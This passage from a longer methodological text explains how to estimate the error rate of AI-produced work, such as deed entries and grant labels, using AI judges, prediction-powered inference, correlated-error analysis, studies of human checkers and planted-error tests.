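All the checks so far need people to read items, which is slow. An AI judge could mark every entry in an archive of a million deeds, and AI judges are already good enough to make this an attractive option. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade spreadsheets and slide decks against long lists of pass-or-fail criteria. The judge agreed with investment bankers 88.2% of the time, while the bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

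An AI judge that usually agrees with human checkers may still be unable to measure an error rate. If 91% of an AI's entries are right, a judge that accepted every entry would agree with a careful clerk 91% of the time and report no errors.

### Correcting one judge

Two numbers describe how a judge behaves. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct entries that it accepts. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong entries that it accepts. If the true accuracy of the work is A, the judge accepts a share q of all entries, made up of correct ones and wrong ones:

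q = sA + f(1 − A)

Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

A = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a county's deed entries. If it accepts 95% of correct entries (its sensitivity) and 40% of incorrect ones (its false-positive rate), the true accuracy of the entries is (0.90 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 91%. If the false-positive rate is 60% instead, the accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The same 90% acceptance rate therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 9% in the first case and 14% in the second.

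So the county needs to know the false-positive rate, and it can measure that only on wrong entries, which are scarce when the AI is good. A clerk who checks 100 random entries might find 10 wrong ones, of which the judge accepted 4. The estimated false-positive rate is then 40%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. Putting those two limits into the formula gives an accuracy of 94% or 76%. If the clerk had ignored the judge and reported 90 correct entries out of 100, the 95% interval for accuracy would have been narrower, from 82% to 95%.

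### Whether a judge saves human work

Choi and colleagues, whose audits of GPT-5.5 came up earlier, worked out when this correction needs fewer human labels than direct checking. Their measure is label efficiency, the number of labels that a plain random audit needs divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge, for the same precision. A value below 1 means that using the judge takes more human work. The formula is:

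label efficiency = A(1 − A)(s − f)² / [A√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − A)√(f(1 − f))]²

For work that is 91% correct, it gives these results:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Judge's overall accuracy | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 10% | 95% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 40% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 10% | 98% | 4.7 |

The judge in the county example is right 92% of the time, but calibrating it takes more than twice as many labels as working without a judge. Small improvements in the judge make a large difference, and an excellent one would cut the clerk's work to about a fifth.

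Choi and colleagues measured the label efficiency of real judges by having eight models mark each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and model. Label efficiency was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, the text benchmark, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many labels as direct checking (a label efficiency of 0.25). GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. The published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

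The most efficient pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with a label efficiency of 1.45, which saves about 31% of the labels. Such a pairing usually won't be available for newly feasible work, because people will give the task to one of the strongest models they can get and won't have a much stronger one to judge it.

Judging also costs money. For the six efficient pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money, and the thresholds ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A five-minute check by a person paid $30 an hour costs $2.50, which is above the threshold for four of the six pairs.

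The calculation favors the judge in two ways. It assumes that an auditor can sample correct and wrong answers separately, but nobody knows which are which before checking them. It also compares the judge with a plain random audit, although stratified audits can do better. More importantly, though, it disadvantages the judge, because this correction isn't the best use of the labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

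The correction above uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If the labels come from a random sample, they are also direct evidence about the work. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses them that way:

estimate = judge's acceptance rate over everything + average gap between human and judge in the sample

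Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the archive. The clerk checks a random sample of 400 entries and accepts 92% of them, while the judge accepts 91% of the same 400. Adding this 1-point gap to the judge's 90% gives an estimate of 91% for the whole archive. The clerk's sample alone would have given 92%, but the judge's higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests that it was slightly easier than the archive as a whole, and the method adjusts for that.

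The method makes no assumption about the judge. A bad judge can't bias the estimate, because the human labels in the sample reveal its average error on this archive. But it can make the estimate less precise, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how often the judge and the clerk disagree. In the county example, the judge is wrong on about 8% of entries and the AI's error rate is about 9%, so the plain method would gain almost nothing from using the judge. If the judge were slightly worse, the clerk would do better to ignore it.

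*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how far to rely on the judge:

estimate = human acceptance rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate over everything − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. When the judge has marked a very large archive, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the clerk's. For the county's judge, the best λ is about 0.5 and reduces the number of labels the clerk has to make by about 28%, whereas the first formula more than doubled the clerk's work.

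The result for the 56 pairs therefore shows that the older correction rarely saves labels, not that AI judges are useless. With a well-chosen λ, a judge with Claude Sonnet 5's record on GPT-5.5 would save roughly 15% of the labels instead of quadrupling the number needed. The saving is less certain in small samples because the auditor has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds uncertainty, as Choi and colleagues note.

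*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, correcting for the judge's errors can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For the clerk with 400 deeds to check, correction would save at most 17 of the 33 hours, which is useful but still leaves at least 200 deeds for a person to read.

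### A test on real newly feasible work

US charities and foundations report each grant they make on a tax return, with a short note on its purpose. The form has no field for whether a grant is for research, so the only way to add up private research funding for universities is to read the notes. Koomullil (2026) did this in *Counting Under Disagreement* for about 800,000 grants worth $126.4 billion, with 121,070 different notes. A rule-based program and three language models labeled every note, and three people independently read a sample of 651.

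The four automated readers' totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Koomullil then built eight sets of predictions whose totals covered the same range and corrected each set against the human labels. The corrected totals were all around $13.5 billion, within $0.4 billion of one another. So the choice of AI reader made little difference to the total once it was corrected with human labels.

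The choice of whose labels to use as the reference mattered much more. It moved the estimate by $3.93 billion, or 2.7 times the sampling interval. The first reader's labels alone gave a total $2.2 billion lower than the labels the three readers agreed on after discussing the notes they had labeled differently. This kind of correction moves the AI's answers toward the human standard, which was the least settled part of this exercise.

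The best set of predictions narrowed the interval by only 3%, because Koomullil had grouped the notes by the automated readers' votes before drawing the human sample, and this grouping had captured most of the information in the votes. With a simple random sample, the same predictions would have cut the variance by a factor of seven.

### Using one calibration for different work

A judge's error rates depend on what it is judging, so calibrating it once and using it everywhere is risky, though it would save far more labor. Suppose the county measures a false-positive rate of 40% on typed deeds, then uses the judge on handwritten ones, where the rate is 60%. If the judge again accepts 90%, the county will report an accuracy of 91% when the true figure is 86%.

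Ameur and colleagues give the exact size of this mistake. If the judge's rates on the new work are s′ and f′, the corrected accuracy is off by:

[A(s′ − s) + (1 − A)(f′ − f)] / (s − f)

For the handwritten deeds, that is 0.143 × 0.20/0.55, or about 5 points. Because the formula divides by s − f, any mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is poor at telling right from wrong.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, in which experts had marked each attempt as a success or failure. Three AI judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes when the record of the agent's steps was short, but only 18% to 48% in the longest records. An agent that takes many steps would therefore look much worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and length itself may not be the cause, since long records may differ from short ones in other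 ways.

They also simulated four agents whose work differed in this way. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so the calibration had no sampling error. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and in 250 attempts it never put the four agents in the right order. When people instead labeled a random sample of each agent's own work, the bias fell below 0.3 points.

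The same thing happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A gap of 0.09 magnifies any calibration error about elevenfold. The smaller gap's 95% interval also included zero, so the judge may have been unable to tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison that reused a single calibration, the correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better.

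Even rewording a prompt may change a judge's errors. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist and varied the prompts that put pressure on them. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made claims about the invented thing. It matched the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the responses that made no such claims, depending on the prompt.

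Those extremes are 1 response in 38 and 7 in 21, and a statistical test couldn't rule out equal rates. The reference labels also came from another language model, not from people. A further test on 300 matched cases is more convincing. By the scorer's labels, telling a model that the user was confident in its knowledge raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reported effect seems to have come from the scorer.

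A county that wants to use a judge should therefore calibrate it on a random sample of the archive it will judge, which prediction-powered inference requires anyway. Before reusing a calibration, the county could compare the judge's error rates across several archives, but that requires labeled samples from each one, and reuse was meant to avoid that labeling.

### Estimating accuracy without human labels

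Because human labels are expensive, a natural alternative is to ask several models the same questions and see how often they agree. Statisticians can analyze the answers with the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which was designed for human readers who make different kinds of mistakes. It is a form of latent class analysis, which treats the true answer as a hidden category to be inferred.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how the calculation works with language models. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then works out how often each model departs from those answers, and uses these error rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to the models that seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. This produces an estimated error rate for each model without anyone having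 to look at the deeds.

With three models and yes-or-no questions, one can see where the information comes from. Assume that each model is equally likely to err on a yes and on a no. If models 1 and 2 have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make their mistakes independently, the share of questions on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

There are three such equations, one for each pair of models, and three unknown error rates. Solving them gives:

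(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If each model is wrong 5% of the time, each pair will agree on 90.5% of the questions, and the formula correctly returns 5%. All three will be wrong on only one question in 8,000.

This depends on conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one model's error doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong. If all three models instead misread the same old abbreviation, which affects 4% of the deeds, and each also makes its own mistakes on a different 1%, each is still wrong 5% of the time.

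| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate of each model | 5% | 5% |
| Agreement between any two models | 90.5% | 98% |
| Estimated error rate of each model | 5% | 1% |
| All three models agree | 85.8% | 97% |
| Wrong answers among those where all agree | 0.015% | 4.1% |

The shared mistake makes the models agree more often, so the method estimates that they are nearly always right. Running them on ten million deeds instead of one million wouldn't reveal the problem, because three models that were wrong only 1% of the time could produce exactly the same pattern of agreement.

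Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Without some assumption about how the models' answers relate to the truth, any panel's answers are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, because the answers might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that the models say yes more often when the true answer is yes doesn't help if that tendency may be arbitrarily weak.

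Outside evidence about the models does help, even if it is only approximate. Suppose human checks show that the county's judge accepts at least 95% of correct entries and at most 60% of wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of the archive, the method of Chen and colleagues puts the true accuracy between 75% and 95%. This range is wide, but it holds however the errors are related. The same reasoning works for a panel of models if someone has checked the panel's combined verdict against human labels.

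Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, are more optimistic about working without labels. Their method also needs three or more models, but it requires the models' errors to be independent only among items with similar features, such as length, language, difficulty and other properties of the text that software can measure. All the models can do badly on faded handwriting, as long as the features include whether a deed is faded. They suggest making the assumption more plausible by using models from different families and varying the prompts at random. With more than three models, researchers can also test the assumption by checking whether different sets of three lead to the same estimates, as they should if it holds.

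This is a real improvement, and the method did well in Egami and Shin's validation study even though its assumption held only approximately. But the shared mistakes an auditor most needs to know about are the ones nobody thought to measure. A mistake that every model makes could also pass the test, since each set of three would underestimate the error rate by the same amount. Egami and Shin acknowledge that their method needs no human labels but makes stronger assumptions about AI errors, while prediction-powered inference needs human labels but makes weaker assumptions. For most newly feasible work, human labels seem the better choice, because a few hundred usually cost very little compared with what the decision is worth.

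### How often models make the same mistakes

Several teams have measured shared errors to see whether they matter in practice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
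|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this excess arises because question writers include tempting wrong answers, which people would also choose more often than the others. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common, which the questions alone can't explain. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

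Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same bias with free-text answers. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

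similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models with independent errors have a similarity of 0, and identical ones have a similarity of 1. (Goel and colleagues also account for how probable each model considered each option.) Across nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation remained for every judge after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct against 41%).

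Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but if the trend has continued, a larger proportion of their mistakes will be ones that other models also make.

A panel of judges is therefore worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges are worth about this many independent ones:

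n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The Dawid-Skene model and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap on any of the four datasets Kohli tried.

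The most important result for an auditor is that when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right on 90.9% of those questions. Independent judges would have been right practically every time. This comparison needs some caution because "right" here means the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people were divided. On some of them, the nine models may have shared a defensible reading that most people didn't. Still, disagreement among people explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer measure.

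Using models from different families helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labeled product data for online shops, the AI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, though together they beat every individual judge.

A high correlation between models' errors doesn't always show that they share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors on such questions. The other studies are a better guide to checking deeds or statutes, where the answer is already on the page.

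On the charity grants, which are newly feasible work, all three of Koomullil's language models differed from the human labels on 3.8% of the sampled notes. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on 0.2%. The people may have been wrong in some of these cases, as Redgrave's expert sometimes was, but the models' agreement doesn't settle that, so an auditor would need someone to look again.

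### What agreement is good for

One study of AI code review had a second model recheck 40 of its decisions, and the model agreed with all 40. Its report, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), does not count this as verification, because the two models might share the same errors. It also notes that even with 40 agreements out of 40, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7%, well above the error rate of around 0.5% that the study was trying to confirm.

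Disagreement between models is much more informative than agreement. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so those questions are a good place for people to start checking. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three models and five people labeled the purpose of 470 comments from scientific peer reviews. The models disagreed among themselves on 69 comments, and their overall label differed from the human one on 30 of those (43%). When the models were unanimous, their label differed from the human one on 17 of 401 comments (4%).

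Someone who read only the 69 disputed comments would have found 64% of the mismatches with 15% of the reading. That is efficient, but they would have missed the other 36%, which the models unanimously approved. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), which used two models to look for problems on insurers' sites, sensibly concludes that disagreement between models can be a reason to send a page for human review, but agreement is not enough to rule out a problem.

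An AI's stated confidence can also guide people to doubtful items, but it doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. A second model can sometimes catch those errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how improbable each word is according to the second model. A high score suggests an error. The second model doesn't have to write anything, so the check takes little enough compute to run on every item. It will miss errors that both models would make, for the reasons above.

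To estimate an error rate as well as find cases to review, people can check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, as in the FDA's method for diagnostic tests. Koomullil tested a more refined version on the charity grants, in which each note's chance of human review depended on how much money it covered and how likely the prediction was to be wrong. With 100 human labels, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% lower than when the chance depended on money alone. When some notes had almost no chance of selection, the intervals missed the true total too often, but giving every note a minimum chance of review reduced this problem. Koomullil also found that accepting the labels that seemed safe and sending people only the rest could make an otherwise sound interval unreliable.

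## How reliable are human checkers, and can known answers test them?

Most of the methods so far rely on people to decide which items are wrong, even when an AI judge does most of the checking. An earlier example assumed that a clerk catches two thirds of the real mistakes.

A catch rate of two thirds may be optimistic. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. These physicians knew medicine, whereas checkers of newly feasible work often have no history of errors to guide them.

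### Rare errors are easy to miss

When an AI gets 98.5% of its entries right, the clerk marks nearly everything correct and gets used to doing so. Psychologists know this problem from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a letter T among Ls. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is now called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only how often a target appears can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

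Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell a target from a non-target about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

Experts show the same effect at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which participants missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common.

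People are most likely to miss the rarest types of target. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item in X-rayed bags. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. An AI might make mistakes in 2% of its entries, but one kind of mistake, such as a price missing three zeros, could be a hundred times rarer, and the clerk would be especially likely to miss it.

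Checking a deed is different from searching an X-ray, though. The clerk compares each entry with the original, so there is less to search. The clerk can also go back and correct a hasty response. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could do this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute such misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. This suggests that short checking sessions might help.

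Feedback also affects the result. In many of these experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which Caruso and colleagues found strengthens the effect. The clerk gets no such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and stretch a category to include borderline cases as it becomes rarer. A clerk who has found nothing wrong for an hour might therefore start marking trivial differences in spelling. It is hard to predict whether rarity will make the clerk report too few errors or too many, so the county would have to test it.

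### Deferring to the AI's answer

A clerk who checks an AI's entry often sees the answer before reading the deed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

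The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The rarity of errors can't explain these drops, because 30% of the supposed AI's later ratings were wrong. The inexperienced group's results are probably the better guide to newly feasible work, which hardly anyone has experience doing. The review says fluent AI writing might worsen automation bias by sounding more certain than it should, but found no study that tested this directly.

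People also defer to AI because disagreeing is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. A form that lets the clerk accept an entry with one click but requires retyping to change it will discourage corrections. The county could instead have the clerk type the price from the deed before the AI's entry appears.

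People may defer less once they have committed to an answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants first identified something themselves, then saw advice that could contradict them and chose whether to switch. Members of the general public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Those rates are far lower than the radiologists' results would suggest, but the tasks were so different that answering first may not be the reason.

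*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also had people answer first. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. Participants caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's good scores. They caught larger errors more often.

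The participants had just watched and scored each video themselves, and more than a quarter of the AI's scores had been planted, so they had better conditions than most spot-checkers. However, a wrong date is easier to spot than a wrong score for a video's pacing.

If 1,000 entries contained 15 errors, a checker as accurate as these participants would catch about 7 of the errors and wrongly object to about 98 correct entries, so someone would need to check the objections.

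### Planting errors to measure the checker

A county can plant errors to find out how many its clerk misses. A colleague takes a batch of 1,000 entries, changes 50 of them to wrong values and keeps a list of the changes. The clerk checks the whole batch without knowing which entries the colleague changed. Afterwards, the colleague compares the clerk's findings with the list, and an adjudicator confirms the other errors the clerk reported. The colleague then restores the 50 original entries.

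Suppose the clerk found 30 of the 50 planted errors and 12 real ones. The clerk caught 60% of the planted errors, so if the clerk is equally good at catching real ones, the 12 are 60% of the total. The batch then contains about 20 real errors, of which the clerk missed 8. In general, if a checker finds s of S planted errors and n real ones:

estimated real errors = n × S / s

The reasoning is the same as in the two-list method for estimating omissions, except that the county makes up one of the lists itself and so has the advantage of knowing exactly what is on it.

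Luck affects the result, especially with few planted errors. If the clerk finds 30 of 50, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 45% to 74%, and the estimate could range from 16 to 27 real errors. If the clerk finds 6 of 10, the estimate could range from 14 to 46. These ranges don't include the role of luck in how many real errors the clerk found.

A bigger danger is that the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the batch really contains 40 errors and the clerk catches 30% of them, or 12. The estimate then depends on how easy the plants are:

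| Planted errors found | Apparent detection rate | Estimated real errors | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 40 | 28 |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 13 | 1 |

The first row is correct because the planted errors are exactly as hard to find as the real ones. In the last row, the clerk seems to have missed one error but has actually missed 28. More plants wouldn't help, because they would only measure the wrong detection rate more precisely. If the plants are harder to find than the real errors, the work looks worse than it is.

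### Making the plants realistic

Someone who invents errors to test checkers will probably think of swapped digits or a misspelled name. The AI's real errors may look much more plausible, such as recording the mortgage a buyer took over as the sale price. Reusing mistakes that an earlier audit found in the AI's work is better, but a person was still able to spot those. Errors found in other ways, for example through a property owner's complaint or a comparison with tax records, are less likely to be easy to spot.

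The usual ways of making a test fair can also make it easier. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers with errors planted in scientific manuscripts. One type changed a number in the abstract, for example from a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one, but left the correct figure in the results. Another reversed a conclusion but left the statements that supported the original one. A careful reader can catch such errors without outside knowledge, but real errors don't always contradict something else in the manuscript.

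Dong and colleagues likewise discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Counting those as misses would have been unfair, but leaving them out means the 44% detection rate applies to relatively clear errors.

Omissions are even harder to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to create them in complete medical notes by removing every trace of one fact from the consultation at a time. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Notes with every trace of a fact removed are therefore not typical of notes with omissions, and a checker's score on them may not show how well the checker finds omissions in ordinary notes.

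One partial solution is to plant several kinds of error and calculate a separate detection rate for each. Suppose the clerk catches 90% of planted typing errors and 10% of planted misreadings, and also finds 18 real typing errors and 2 real misreadings. The estimate is 18/0.9 + 2/0.1, or 40 real errors. If the colleague had planted only typing errors, the estimate would have been 20/0.9, or about 22. Even with separate rates, the estimate leaves out any kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

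### Threat images in airport scans

Many countries require airport screeners to work with planted targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real traveler's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to train and monitor individual screeners, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

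Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and told the students the answers to those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. Planted errors might therefore improve a checker's accuracy as well as measure it.

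In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common planted target. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

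This creates a problem for the formula. If all the planted errors are wrong prices, the clerk will watch for wrong prices, catch most of them and seem thorough, while finding no more wrong dates than before. The detection rate also comes from a batch that contains planted errors. In the example with 20 real errors, adding 50 planted ones raised the share of wrong entries from 2% to about 7%. The clerk may do worse on next month's batch if it has no planted errors, so the county should either keep planting them or not assume that the rate still holds.

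### Planting errors for an AI checker

AI checkers can be tested in the same way, and they sometimes miss most of the errors. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning. The model rated the data as accurate and suggested minor changes, 12 of which the researchers thought added value. The researchers then inserted 39 errors, including wrong publication dates, swapped rows and columns, and random sentences. They told the model to compare the data carefully with the documents, and it found 2 of the errors.

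The model's earlier approval is nearly worthless as evidence, because a model that detects 5% of errors would miss all of ten real errors about 59% of the time. A second person had also checked the original data, which gave the researchers another reason to trust it. The model dates from 2024, and the researchers deliberately used a simple method, giving it five documents at a time, so the result is little evidence of how current models would perform. But anyone can run this test on a current model in an afternoon, and it makes sense to do so before relying on an AI checker.

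Fox and colleagues found in 2026 that AI judges were worse at catching missing facts in medical notes than at catching added or changed ones. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and had eight AI judge designs score each note against a transcript of the consultation. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when something was added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't produce usable detection.

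Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better than asking whether anything was missing. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, but still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. The same approach should work for a list of crimes, where a checker can go through the statutes and see whether each apparent crime is on the list.

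In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similarly low rates. If this holds more widely, people should spend a larger share of their time looking for omissions and leave more of the search for additions to AI judges.

### Giving the AI cases with known answers

Known answers can also test the AI that does the work. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes giving an AI a verified case, along with copies that each contain one deliberate mistake. In a small trial, she gave ChatGPT the results of a student chemistry experiment and asked it to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. It noticed three of the five mistakes.

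One of the mistakes ChatGPT missed was a change from 2.75 milliliters of the starting chemical to 2.75 liters. It accepted the liters, adjusted the rest of the calculation to fit, reported a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. When Lavinda replied that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong, ChatGPT found both mistakes it had missed. But it kept the 51.2% yield for the corrected volume, when the right figure was about 55.5%, so someone may still need to check the corrections of a checker that finds an error.

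When given the same challenge about the verified case, ChatGPT kept the correct yield but raised doubts that had little basis. The protocol includes a case with nothing wrong in it because otherwise an AI that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The trial was tiny, with one run per case and an unidentified model, and Lavinda graded the answers herself, so the design is more useful than the score of three out of five.

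A synthetic archive, a collection of made-up documents whose contents the tester already knows, applies the same idea on a larger scale. Anthropic used one to validate Clio, its system for summarizing what people use Claude for, by checking whether Clio could recover the known mix of topics. A county could use one to test for double counting, which checks of single entries miss. If 300 of 10,000 made-up deeds were duplicates and the AI reported 10,000 sales instead of 9,700, its total for the county's real deeds would probably be too high as well.

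Synthetic archives are usually easier than real ones. An artificial deed has no water stains unless someone adds them, and if a language model wrote it, the wording may be unusually easy for other language models to process. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds they had set using artificial errors carried over to notes from commercial products. Synthetic archives can still reveal faults worth fixing, but a good result on one doesn't give an error rate for the real archive.

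### Testing without knowing the answer

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, but it is clear how the answer should change when the input changes. Software testers call a test that checks for the expected change a metamorphic test. If someone edits a deed to raise the price by $10,000, the price the AI records should go up by the same amount. If they change only the buyer's name, the recorded price shouldn't change. Renumbering the sections of a legal code should leave the AI's count of the crimes in it unchanged.

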